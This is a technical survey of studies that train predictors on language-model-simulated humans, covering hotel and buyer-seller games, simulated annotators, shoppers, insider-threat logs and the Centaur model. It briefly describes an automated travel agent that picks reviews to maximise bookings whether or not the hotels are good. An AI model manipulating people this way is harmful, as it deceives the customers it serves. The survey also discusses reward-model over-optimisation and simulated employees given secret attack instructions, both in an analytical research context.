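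Oddly, the small LSTM was slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned language model that had generated its training data. This may be because the language model made each prediction by writing out a choice, while the LSTM learned from thousands of such choices and so averaged out some of their randomness.

The last method in the table uses the data from the 110 people twice, first to fine-tune the generator and then to train the predictor alongside the generator's output. Shapira and colleagues call this DUAL, for "Double Use of human data for Augmented Learning". Adding the human data to the predictor's training set left accuracy unchanged but reduced the ECE from 0.15 to 0.08. Fine-tuning the generator on real choices had therefore not been enough to make the predictor well calibrated.

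It is not obvious why so few people had so much effect. If there were 1,000 simulated players and every player counted equally, adding 110 people would move the predictor's probabilities only about a tenth of the way towards the human ones. In the group's 2023 project, each pass through the training data ended with the human games, which gives them extra influence. If the researchers kept that order here, it would help explain the result.

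### Reactions to the past and reactions to the review

Why was Qwen's data better than Llama's? Shapira and colleagues compared each generator's players with people in two ways. For sentiment, they sorted reviews into five groups by score and worked out how often players booked in each. For history, they did the same for 21 situations: the first round, four combinations of choice and outcome after one round, and 16 combinations of the last two choices and outcomes after that. They then measured how similar the simulated and human lists of booking rates were, using cosine similarity:

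cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (√(x₁² + x₂² + …) × √(y₁² + y₂² + …)).

The similarity score equals 1 when the two lists are proportional. Because booking rates can't be negative, even very different players can score highly. Suppose people book 80% of the time after a good experience and 40% after a bad one, while simulated players ignore their experience and always book 60% of the time. The similarity is still 0.72/(0.894 × 0.849) = 0.95. All the real comparisons were between about 0.94 and 1, so small differences in this score can reflect large differences in behaviour. The score also doesn't measure differences in overall booking rate, so simulated players who booked half as often as people in every situation would still score 1.

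Generators whose players reacted to past rounds more like people do produced more accurate predictors, but the trend was the opposite for reactions to sentiment. Shapira and colleagues conclude that predicting choices in this game depends mainly on strategy, with history as the dominant factor.

That goes a little too far, since the sentiment baseline gets most of the way to the best accuracy without any history. A more modest reading that fits both facts is that every generator could tell a good review from a bad one, so sentiment did little to separate them. They differed in whether their players became suspicious after a disappointment, which the predictor could learn from only some of them. Closely matching people's average reaction to sentiment may even be a bad sign if a generator does so by reacting to nothing else. But each trend rests on only seven sources of data (the five generators,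 the fine-tuned Llama and the sentiment baseline), so the negative trend in particular could be due to chance.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence that history matters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and generated players again, but gave the model only the last round or the last two. Predictors trained on these players were less accurate than those trained on players with a full history. This suggests that the phone company's simulated customers should have every earlier offer and its outcome available when deciding on a renewal.

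Using chat models to generate the data may have made it less useful here. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared base models, which have had no post-training, with chat versions from the same developers. The models forecast 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. The base model's forecasts correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons, including 32 of 36 in a persuasion game between a buyer and a seller. In the first round of that game, before any history existed, the chat versions won by 30 to 23. The proposed explanation is that post-training favours behaviour people approve of, which doesn't include retaliating against someone who has deceived you. These were direct forecasts, so it is not yet known whether base models would also generate better training data.

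In the hotel game, the messages come from the other player, not the person whose choices are being predicted. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people's own words predict what they will do. In the study, 42 students played a game like the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides gain if they cooperate but each can gain more by betraying a cooperative partner. The students played six rounds with each of five AI agents and could chat before every decision. Eight language models then forecast whether the students would cooperate. The AUC was 0.80 with only the record of earlier decisions, 0.70 with only the dialogue, and 0.79 with both.

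The dialogue barely improved predictions because the models relied too heavily on what students said they would do. Students promised cooperation in 96% of their statements about their next move and broke more than a quarter of those promises. Adding the current round's chat to the current game's decisions raised the models' accuracy from 76% to 95% on rounds where students kept their word, but lowered it from 65% to 17% on rounds where they broke it. These effects nearly cancelled out, so accuracy across all rounds with a statement rose only from 73% to 74%.

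Zhang and colleagues also examined 53 rounds of that game in which students announced their move in advance. The models predicted a 69% chance that students would keep their word, but they did so in 40% of the rounds. When the prompt listed what each student had said and then done in every earlier round, the prediction fell to 40%. A phone company could do the same for customers who say they are about to leave by recording how often each has said so before and stayed.

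### An earlier simulation built from rules

The group wrote simulated players by hand before it used language models as players. The task in the 2023 project was harder because the test used agents absent from the training data, a set-up known as off-policy evaluation. The predictors learned from the 210 people who had faced one set of six agents, then forecast the choices of 35 others who had faced a different six.

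Each simulated player picked at random among three rules. Under the trustful rule, it booked only if the agent's recent reviews had matched the quality of the hotels. Under the language-based rule, it booked if a language model judged the current review to be worth at least 8. Under the random rule, it tossed a coin. Players also learned, because in every round the probability of each rule shrank by a small random factor and the remainder went to an "oracle" that always made the correct choice. With the researchers' settings, the oracle's probability was about 4% after ten rounds.

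Adding these players to the human data raised the LSTM's accuracy from 82.6% to 83.6%. Most of the gain came from hard cases, the 15% of decisions on which 15 separately trained copies of the original LSTM disagreed. Accuracy on these rose from 53.7% to 60.8%. The benefit disappeared if the simulated players didn't improve with experience. Training on simulated players alone gave 78.6% accuracy, which Shapira and colleagues called disappointing, and they dropped the idea. So simulated players that followed hand-written rules could supplement human data but not replace it. Later, training only on players simulated by Qwen gave better predictions than training on human data, though the task was easier and the human data came from 110 people instead of 210.

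The rule-based players also complicate the finding that resemblance to people makes simulated players better training data. The correlation between their booking rates and people's, grouped by the last two rounds, was 0.65 for the full mixture of rules and 0.79 for players who used only the language-based rule and the oracle. Yet the full mixture was better training data. Removing the random rule reduced the benefit by about a tenth, even though its coin tosses look nothing like human choices. The researchers suspect that the noise made the predictor more robust. Resemblance to people may be a useful guide, but a generator is better judged by how well the resulting predictor does on real people.

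The project also found that adding one simulated player per person brought about 30% of the improvement that doubling the number of people would have brought. In the 2026 study, Shapira and colleagues claim that adding simulated players to an existing human sample brings more benefit than collecting more human data, but they had no further people with whom to test this. The earlier result suggests that an extra human player helps more than a simulated one, at least when the simulated players are rule-based. Their claim may well be right per dollar, since a simulated player costs so little.

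### Buyers and sellers

To test whether their results depended on hotels, the researchers used *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a collection of games built for comparing language models with people. It covers bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion, with 13 language models and 3,405 human participants. In the persuasion game, the seller knows whether a product is good, while the buyer knows only the probability that it is. The seller earns a point from every sale. Buying a good product earns the buyer M(v − 1), where v is the product's value relative to its price and M sets the monetary scale. Buying a bad product costs the buyer M.

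In GLEE, people earned more than all 13 models in persuasion, both as buyers and as sellers, but less than all of them in price negotiation. These large differences suggest that language models may be a poor source of training data for predicting human choices.

For the new test, Shapira and colleagues used 90 versions of the persuasion game in which the seller writes freely and faces the same buyer for 20 rounds. They trained predictors on games between two language models and tested them on 90 games with human buyers. For comparison, they trained other predictors on 72 of the human games at a time and tested them on the remaining 18. Buyers in this dataset bought about 92% of the time, so always predicting "buy" would be about 92% accurate, and the researchers therefore used AUC instead of accuracy.

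Predictors trained on 1,024 simulated games beat those trained on 72 human games when they could see at least the last four rounds, but had no clear advantage when they could see only the last two. This extends the hotel result to a game with free-form messages and different payoffs, and again suggests that access to earlier rounds matters. It also shows that simulated buyers can imitate people poorly and still be useful for training, because AUC depends only on how the predictions are ranked.

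The evidence is thinner than in the hotel game. There are 14 simulated games for every human one. The researchers found the 1,024 threshold by adding simulated games until the predictor came out ahead, and they used the same human games for the test. If human buyers refused as rarely as buyers in the whole dataset, their 1,800 decisions include only about 140 refusals. The AUCs were also modest, none much above 0.7.

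### Limits and misuse

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. Both settings are persuasion games, and the hotel game has only six agents, all with simple rules. The predictors were tested on new people but familiar agents and hotels. The researchers also can't predict for which kinds of agent or which decisions simulated data will fail, and they leave this as the main open question.

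They see an ethical benefit in needing less personal data, but they also warn that better predictions of people's choices could serve malicious ends. The 2023 paper gives the example of a company that could use such a predictor to push customers into bad deals. It also describes a similar automated travel agent from 2022, which predicted how a traveller would respond to each possible review and chose reviews to get as many bookings as possible, whether or not the hotels were good. Cheap simulated players would make such an agent easier to build. Poor calibration might not hinder it much, since it only has to identify the review most likely to work.

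## Simulated annotators, readers, shoppers and employees as training data

Researchers have also trained models on simulated behaviour in settings that look nothing like a game. The table lists four of them.

| Simulated people | Recorded behaviour | Model trained on it | Test on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who compare chatbot answers | Which of two answers they prefer | A chatbot | Yes, with human judges |
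| Readers who guess whether AI wrote a text | "AI" or "human" | A predictor of readers' guesses, then a model that writes hints for readers | Yes, with 693 volunteers |
| Online shoppers | Clicks, searches and purchases, with the shopper's thoughts | A model that infers shoppers' thoughts from their clicks | Yes, on real clicks |
| Office staff | Logins, emails, file use and network traffic | Detectors of staff who attack their employer | No |

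### Annotators and the need for noise

Developers post-train chatbots partly on human preferences. Annotators read an instruction and two answers, and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) simulated the annotators so that researchers could compare training methods without paying people each time.

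The best single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three human annotators 68% of the time, about as often as another human annotator did (66%). But GPT-4 was far too consistent to reproduce the variation among people. When Dubois and colleagues compared one choice with the majority of three others from the same source, people differed from the majority 35% of the time and GPT-4 only 10%.

They therefore built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from several language models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the pool's choices at random. If an annotator would choose the first answer with probability p, the recorded choice is the first answer with probability

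0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

A 90% preference becomes 70%, and a 60% preference becomes 55%. The better answer is still preferred, but its lead over 50% is halved, so detecting a small preference takes about four times as many comparisons.

This noise mattered because it worsens over-optimisation. As a developer trains a chatbot on human preferences, people like its answers more at first and then less, even though the reward model's scores keep rising. Each score reflects both quality and error, so a developer who generates 1,024 answers and keeps the one with the highest score will often keep one whose score is too high. Noisy choices make the reward model's errors larger, so more answers are overrated.

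The decline never appeared when GPT-4 was the only annotator, so a researcher using it would have concluded that developers could safely optimise for much longer. The researcher would also have ranked picking the best of 1,024 answers well above PPO, a method that adjusts the chatbot itself. Human judges ranked PPO higher. Dubois and colleagues offer the noise explanation as a hypothesis, and random reversals seemed to produce the decline even without the pool of 13, which supports this hypothesis.

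The noisy pool ranked training methods much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across all the systems compared. For the six systems that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94, and the two rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring methods.

The same pool was useless for training a chatbot that people would like. Human judges compared several versions of a chatbot with an older OpenAI model:

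| Source of the preferences used in training | How often people preferred the chatbot |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy pool of 13 simulated annotators | 43% |
| GPT-4 alone | 50% |
| Human annotators | 55% |

GPT-4's choices produced about half the improvement that human choices did. The simulated annotators that were best for comparing training methods were the worst for developing a model, because a researcher comparing methods needs training to go wrong in the same ways it would with people, while a developer wants the clearest signal available.

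Simulated and human annotators also shared a bias toward long answers. Picking the best of 16 answers by reward score roughly doubled the average answer length, from 278 to 570 characters. Agreement between simulated and human annotators can partly reflect such a shared bias.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* reports that later research found AI-generated preferences can train chatbots about as well as human ones. But the paper's own experiment, which measured whether people made better decisions, gave a much worse result.

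### Readers who can't be fooled

The experiment used Reddit posts written before ChatGPT's release and AI rewrites of those posts. Volunteers saw one text at a time, with a few hints about what to look for, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. The hints never gave a verdict, but they could suggest one. For example, one AI text described someone as "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint about its neatly balanced emotions would suggest an AI wrote it, while a hint about its informal vocabulary would suggest a person did.

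To train a model to write hints people can use, the researchers first trained a choice predictor on 21,263 human guesses. The predictor matched 71% of new guesses when given the text and the hints, but only 61% when given the text alone, so the hints influenced people's guesses. The researchers then had the language model Qwen 3.6 write eight sets of hints for each text, and rewarded it for sets that the predictor predicted would lead readers to the right answer.

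To test whether simulated readers could replace the volunteers, they repeated the process with the same number of guesses from Qwen itself. These guesses, the simulated judgements mentioned earlier, were right 76.4% of the time, against 51.3% for people. Qwen's guesses were also far more uniform. Always predicting the most common guess for a given text and set of hints would match 95% of the simulated guesses but only 73% of the human ones.

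Finally, they randomly assigned each of 693 new volunteers to receive hints from one of four models and recorded 7,455 guesses. The percentages below are adjusted for differences between texts and between volunteers.

| What the hint-writing model learned from | All texts | Human-written texts | AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human guesses | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Simulated guesses | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
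| Whether its own verdicts were right | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| AI-generated preferences between hints | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

Simulated guesses were thus a poor substitute for human ones, and not clearly better than rewarding the model for its own correct verdicts. It isn't certain that they helped. The experiment had no group without hints, and the 95% confidence interval for the 55.1% (50.9% to 59.2%) includes the 51.3% that people had scored with the original hints.

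The researchers suspect that Qwen could already recognise AI writing. A simulated reader that already knows the answer will give it whether the hints are good or bad, so the predictor can't learn from its answers which hints mislead people. Yet misleading hints were the main problem. On AI-written texts, volunteers in the first stage were right 65% of the time when the hints focused on signs of AI, and 37% when they focused on signs of a human author.

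The simulation was also crude. The printed prompt instructs the model to judge whether the text is by an AI or a human, with no persona and no mention of how well people usually do at this task. A better prompt might have reduced the gap, but it would have had to make the model overlook clues as people do.

AI-generated preferences failed for a related reason. Qwen judged which of two sets of hints was better, using criteria such as clarity and relevance. When the text was AI-written, 84% of the hints it chose focused on signs of a human author, and accuracy with hints of that kind was 37%. The researchers didn't train a model on human preferences between hints. That might have failed too, because people don't always prefer the explanations that help them most.

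The phone company would face the same problem if it wanted to reword its renewal letter so that customers notice a new fee. Suppose half of its real customers miss the fee in the current letter, but every simulated customer finds it in every version. The company could not learn from the simulated customers which wording is clearest, however many it generated.

### Shoppers who buy too much or too little

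Shopping sites record customers' actions one by one, so researchers can test a simulated shopper at every step. The model receives the current page and the customer's earlier actions, and predicts the next action. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the customer's action exactly, with the same button or product, the same search words, or an exit from the site at the same moment.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, tested how well language models predict customers' actions in 31,865 Amazon sessions. The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 11.9% of actions. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 4.3% to 16.7% after fine-tuning on real sessions. It reached 17.3% when the training data also included a reason for each action, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented after seeing what the customer did.

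They repeated the test on *OPeRA* (2025), a smaller collection of real shopping sessions that includes information about each shopper. *ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same approaches on both datasets.

| Dataset and study | Prompted | Fine-tuned on actions | Fine-tuned on actions and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Lu and colleagues | 4.3% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Amazon, Hou and colleagues | 7.0% | 20.8% | 15.1% |
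| OPeRA, Lu and colleagues | 4.1% | 32.0% | 35.1% |
| OPeRA, Hou and colleagues | 6.1% | 29.4% | 33.0% |

Real data raised accuracy every time, while the added reasons helped in three comparisons and hurt in one. *Shop-R1* (2025) replaces some of the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives a reward for good ones. In Hou and colleagues' tests, it reached 37.2% on OPeRA but only 16.5% on the Amazon sessions.

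The Amazon figures are less impressive than they look. Another trained simulator, Customer-R1, scored 28.0% on the Amazon test without correctly predicting any purchases. If 322 of the 357 test sessions ended with the customer leaving, a model that always predicts "leave" would get exactly the same score. Customer-R1's separate score for predicting departures is also consistent with it always predicting "leave". On this measure, that strategy would beat every method in the comparison except Hou and colleagues' own, which scored 31.3%. OPeRA provides better evidence that training teaches a model how people browse, because fine-tuning on actions raised accuracy there from 4.9% to 27.5% even with each session's final action excluded.

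Language models prompted to act as shoppers behave differently from real customers. Lu and colleagues found that people searched 2.82 times per session on average and rarely used filters, while prompted models tended to keep their first search, filter the results and buy something. When one customer searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling, the fine-tuned Qwen predicted the correction, but Claude clicked on a product. Lu and colleagues suspect that prompted models behave this way because developers train and test them on completing tasks, which in a shop means making a purchase.

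Training simulators on real sessions can reduce purchases too much. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (Tang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators over whole sessions on a large Asian shopping site. Real users had a conversion rate (how often browsing leads to a purchase) of 13.5%. Two prompted simulators had rates of 64% and 31%, while all the trained ones had rates below 8%.

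Their own simulator, RecVerse, reached only 4.9%, although its training rewarded it for matching the number of clicks and purchases in real sessions. The reward may be part of the problem. For each type of action, the penalty is

|simulated count − real count| / (real count + 0.1).

The penalty is 1/0.1 = 10 if the simulated customer buys once when the real one bought nothing, but only 1/1.1, or about 0.9, if the simulated customer buys nothing when the real one bought once. When a purchase is uncertain, the simulator therefore scores best by not buying. RecVerse already bought too rarely before this stage of training, at 5.5%, so the reward isn't the original cause, but it provided little incentive to buy more often. Human judges who compared sessions for realism preferred the real one to RecVerse's 74% of the time.

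All these studies test the simulated shoppers themselves, and Hou and colleagues also used theirs as training data. Their simulator, ShopMind, keeps a written record of what a shopper believes, is unsure about and intends to do. At each step it proposes four actions, predicts the next two steps after each, and chooses one with the help of a small model trained on real sessions. The researchers generated about 7,200 sessions, kept the best 5,000 and trained another model on them to infer a shopper's thoughts from clicks alone.

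They then applied this model to real customers of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and gave its descriptions to a language model that predicted which product each customer would click next. The descriptions raised the AUC, the chance of ranking a clicked product above one the customer didn't click, from 0.644 to 0.716. When the same small model hadn't been trained on the simulated data, its descriptions lowered the AUC to 0.608. The pattern was the same when a different language model made the predictions.

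Simulated shoppers improved a forecast about real ones, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from simulating whole sessions. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the simulated shoppers' thoughts, so the small model may mainly have learned to describe shoppers as well as the large one does. Having the large model annotate real sessions would have tested this.

### Employees and insider-threat detectors

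Companies rarely share logs of what their staff do, which makes it hard to train software to spot an employee stealing files. In *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), language models play the staff of a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, with 20 employees each, for a simulated month. Every employee has a role, a personality and a separate virtual computer. They plan their days, hold meetings, email each other and work on documents or code. Some have secret instructions to carry out one of 15 kinds of attack alongside their normal work. The system records logins, emails, web browsing, file use, network traffic and low-level computer activity. It can label the attacks automatically because it scheduled them.

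Yu and colleagues trained four kinds of detector on these logs and tested them on CERT, an older dataset that is also synthetic but follows fixed rules. One detector, DS-IID, was about 81% accurate whichever simulated organisation its training data came from. The other three were only 26% to 39% accurate.

Detectors trained on CERT did no better on Chimera's logs, and three of the four flagged everything as an attack. Yu and colleagues conclude that Chimera's data generalise better than CERT's, but that conclusion rests largely on DS-IID's results. No detector was tested on logs from a real company, so the study can't show whether any would catch a real thief or how many innocent employees they would flag.

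### Where simulated data helped

Simulated data failed when the language model had knowledge or aims that real people lacked, and these affected the behaviour that the second model had to learn. Qwen could recognise AI writing, so its guesses revealed little about the mistakes people make. Models prompted to act as shoppers tended to finish the task, so a predictor trained on them would expect too many purchases. More capable language models may make the knowledge problem worse, since they will notice even more of the clues that people miss.

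The successes required correct rankings rather than accurate amounts. Dubois and colleagues needed to rank training methods correctly, and Hou and colleagues needed to do the same for products. All of ShopMind's 7,200 sessions ended in a purchase, which makes them useless for estimating how often people buy, but the click forecast didn't use that rate. Accuracy in the hotel game likewise depended only on identifying the more likely choice.

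Simulated data can still fail when a model only needs to learn the order of the options. The hint-writing model learned from comparisons between eight sets of hints for the same text, and simulated readers still gave it poor training data. Simulated people seem to need to respond as real people do to whatever is being varied. A researcher can check this with a small test before generating thousands of decisions, by showing a few dozen people and the simulated readers the same text with two different sets of hints. If the hints change people's answers but not the simulated readers' answers, adding more simulated readers won't help.

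Both successes also depended partly on human data. Dubois and colleagues adjusted their simulated annotators to match human disagreement, and ShopMind's actions came from a model trained on 30,000 moments from real shopping sessions.

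## Fine-tuning language models on recorded human choices

If simulated customers buy too often, a researcher can rewrite the prompt, which leaves the language model unchanged, or change the model itself by fine-tuning it on records of what people chose. In the hotel game, fine-tuning turned the worst of five data generators into the best. Elsewhere, its benefits have depended heavily on how closely the new task resembles the recorded one.

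### How the training works

The researcher writes each recorded choice as text, such as "Your bill is $40 a month. You can renew at 20% off. You choose to refuse." Training uses the same penalty, or loss, as for a choice predictor, applied here to the last word:

loss = −ln p(the option the person chose).

If the model gave "refuse" a probability of 5%, the loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.00, compared with 1.20 if it gave 30%. Training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss, then repeats this with more trials.

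Suppose 70% of the phone company's customers accept this offer and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the rest.

| Probability the model gives to "accept" | Loss if the customer accepts | Loss if the customer refuses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.93 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the true rate, so training on real choices pulls the overconfident model's 95% for "accept" down towards the true 70%. At 95%, its average loss is higher than if it had predicted 50%, even though "accept" is the more common choice.

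Researchers usually calculate the loss only on the words that record a human choice, since they don't need the model to write instructions. They can then use the fine-tuned model to predict a choice by reading the probabilities it assigns to the options, or to generate simulated data by having it play the game and sampling each choice according to those probabilities.

### Centaur and Psych-101

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments cover gambling, memory, learning and planning, among other subjects. They rewrote each experiment as text by hand, and each document contains one participant's whole session.

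The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's openly available language model. They left its original weights unchanged and added small trainable matrices to its layers. A layer with an 8,000 × 8,000 matrix has 64 million weights. Adding the product of an 8,000 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 8,000 matrix changes the layer's output but requires training only 128,000 weights. The added matrices totaled 0.15% of the model's size, and training took about five days on a single graphics processor. The model went through the data only once because further passes led to overfitting.

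Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, as well as on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average loss per response for Centaur, the original Llama, and established psychological models.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
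| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's loss of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%, to the option a person chose. Llama typically assigned 56%, and the psychological models 57%. Centaur beat the psychological models in all but one experiment.

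The comparison put the psychological models at a slight disadvantage. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters per model to all participants, while psychologists normally fit these models to each person separately. For the three-option task, they used the parameters from a two-option task. The resulting loss of 0.98 is not much better than the loss from guessing, ln 3 = 1.10.

The new experiments also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. Psych-101 already contains a version of the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two places, where a second choice may win a reward. That version is about spaceships, and the new one is about magic carpets. Logical reasoning was a new subject, and there Centaur typically gave people's responses a probability of 19%. Guessing among the five options of a standard law-school admission question would give 20%,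 though this comparison is rough because the average may include other kinds of response. Centaur improved on Llama in every test, but these results don't show that it predicts well in subjects far from its training data.

### Predicting the next choice and generating a whole session

All these losses measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice from that person's real history. A data generator has to produce the history as well. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* with a game in which players choose repeatedly between two slot machines. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swap halfway through. People switch machines a few rounds after the swap. A rule that repeats the last choice predicts nearly every round of a person's record, because the record includes the person's switch.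 When the same rule has to generate the choices, it repeats its own last choice and mostly stays with the machine it started on.

Centaur had some of this weakness. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama, although those choices came from a simple learning formula and are only a stand-in for human play. When Centaur played alone, it adapted less after the swap. In some runs it never left the first machine, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama, without fine-tuning, adapted more normally.

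Namazova and colleagues used real human data for the horizon task, in which players choose freely between two machines either once or six times. People explore more when they have six choices, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect when it played alone, and its choices did not improve over the six rounds as people's did. In earlier simulations of the same task by Binz and colleagues, however, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.12, against 52.78 for people, and explored about as much as they did. Both findings can be true if Centaur explores a normal amount overall but doesn't adjust to the number of choices left.

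Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that wasn't in Psych-101. Players must work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. A psychological model built for the task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and generated more realistic ones.

For the phone company, a model like Centaur is therefore safer for forecasting next year's renewals from each customer's record than for generating ten-year customer histories. A low loss on real histories is not evidence that a model can generate histories well. Fine-tuned generators don't always fail at this, however, since the one in the hotel game produced ten-round games that were good training data.

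### Does Centaur need a theory?

Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language", and present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. The tests described above don't support a claim that broad, and Centaur has since failed to play like people in the 11–20 game. In *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, Whalen quotes Binz as saying that the model "needs to be externally validated by the research community".

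In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object to the theoretical ambition behind Centaur. They argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms and therefore rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could probably learn to predict such data if trained on them. If its predictions were poor, nobody would know whether the fault lay in the training data, the network design or one of its 70 billion parameters. They conclude that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

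Orr and colleagues do praise the dataset, as do Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*. They also recommend developing Centaur as a practical predictor for uses where mistakes are not dangerous. Orr and colleagues' objection therefore matters little for generating training data, which only requires realistic choices. It does raise a practical problem, because without a theory to give some idea in advance of where Centaur will fail, users have to find out by testing it against people's choices.

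A partial answer in the original paper is to use Centaur to improve theories instead of treating it as one. Binz and colleagues took an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model's explanation was that people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break ties. They turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. A new formula that combined counting ratings with following the more reliable expert fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did. On a measure where lower is better, the new formula scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5, and the first formula 181.7.

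In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues questioned whether the fine-tuning was necessary. They gave ordinary language models information about the rewards in the two-step task and had them predict people's choices. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, had a loss of 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that if such different systems can match people's choices about equally well, a match is not evidence of humanlike mechanisms.

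That argument holds without the experiment, which is weak evidence against fine-tuning. Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate each model's probabilities from 150 repeated answers at a temperature of 0, a setting that hides most of a model's uncertainty. They covered 300 decisions, while Centaur's figure comes from 9,702. More seriously, when they removed the current trial's reward from the input, the loss rose to 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.69 for GPT-5.1, and giving both options equal probability also yields a loss of 0.69. People choose before they see the reward, so much of the models' original match to human choices may have come from information that players did not have when they chose.

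Several of Centaur's developers have since put it to a narrower use. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which language models propose two rival theories of how people choose between products, design experiments to distinguish between them, and rewrite whichever theory does worse. Centaur replaced the participants in all 25 cycles. The team doesn't directly answer the objection about mechanisms, but accepts that Centaur's behaviour differs from people's in places. (Strittmatter also worked on the critique by Namazova and colleagues.)

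The researchers then tested the final theories on ten experiments with real people. In the better theory, people check product ratings in order of reliability and stop if the products differ enough on one of them. Otherwise, they weigh all the ratings together. This theory predicted the share of people who chose each product with a mean squared error of 0.021, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 14 percentage points. The two textbook theories that the system started from had mean squared errors of 0.110 and 0.161. Theories that the same system developed with human participants reached 0.018, but they had an advantage because they were derived from these ten experiments.

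Jagadish and colleagues explain that Centaur only had to capture the differences between the competing theories, not the exact choice rates. The task also avoided Centaur's known weaknesses because it closely resembled one in Psych-101, gave players no feedback, and made each choice independent of the last, so a simulated player couldn't get stuck repeating itself. The researchers recommend switching to human participants once the theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from the training data. This was a single run on one kind of task, but it is a good example of a simulator that is useful without being accurate throughout.

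### New conditions are easier than new studies

Psych-101 has little information about who the participants were and mostly covers learning and decision-making. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SocSci210, a dataset closer to what pollsters and marketers need. It contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, all from a programme that runs social science studies on representative samples of Americans. Each record gives a person's demographic profile, the experimental condition (such as which news story the person read), the question and the answer.

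Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned two fairly small models on 170 experiments and tested them on 40 others. In separate tests, they trained on three-quarters of the conditions or questions within studies and predicted answers for the rest. They converted every answer scale to run from 0 to 1 and scored the models by the Wasserstein distance between predicted and human answers, so lower scores are better.

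| What was new in the test | Model | Before fine-tuning | After | Improvement | Spreading answers evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole study | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.205 | 0.151 | 26% | 0.203 |
| The whole study | Llama 3 8B | 0.219 | 0.153 | 30% | 0.203 |
| The question | Llama 3 8B | 0.224 | 0.114 | 49% | 0.165 |
| The condition | Llama 3 8B | 0.219 | 0.063 | 71% | 0.180 |

The percentage improvements are large partly because both models started out worse than a baseline that spreads answers evenly over the scale. On new studies, the fine-tuned Qwen was 13% better than GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt. That advantage fell to about 6% when GPT-4o's prompt included five people's answers to a similar question, which improved its score from 0.174 to 0.161.

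The 71% gain on new conditions is much larger, and it is the most useful result for a company that has already tested several offers and wants to predict another. But the training data included answers to the same question from people in the same study under other conditions. If the conditions made little difference, the model could score well by repeating those answers, so the gain doesn't prove that it learned how a new condition changes them. The comparison doesn't include a simple baseline that predicts the average answers from the other conditions, which would have shown how much more the model had learned.

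Kolluri and colleagues also report that, in new conditions, the fine-tuned model's answers were closer to the participants' answers than a fresh sample of people's answers would be (a distance of 0.063 against 0.090). That baseline seems too lenient. On a scale from 0 to 1, resampling n people's answers produces an average distance of at most 0.5/√n, so an average of 0.090 would require groups of about 30 people or fewer. The typical study had nearly 2,000 participants, spread over several conditions.

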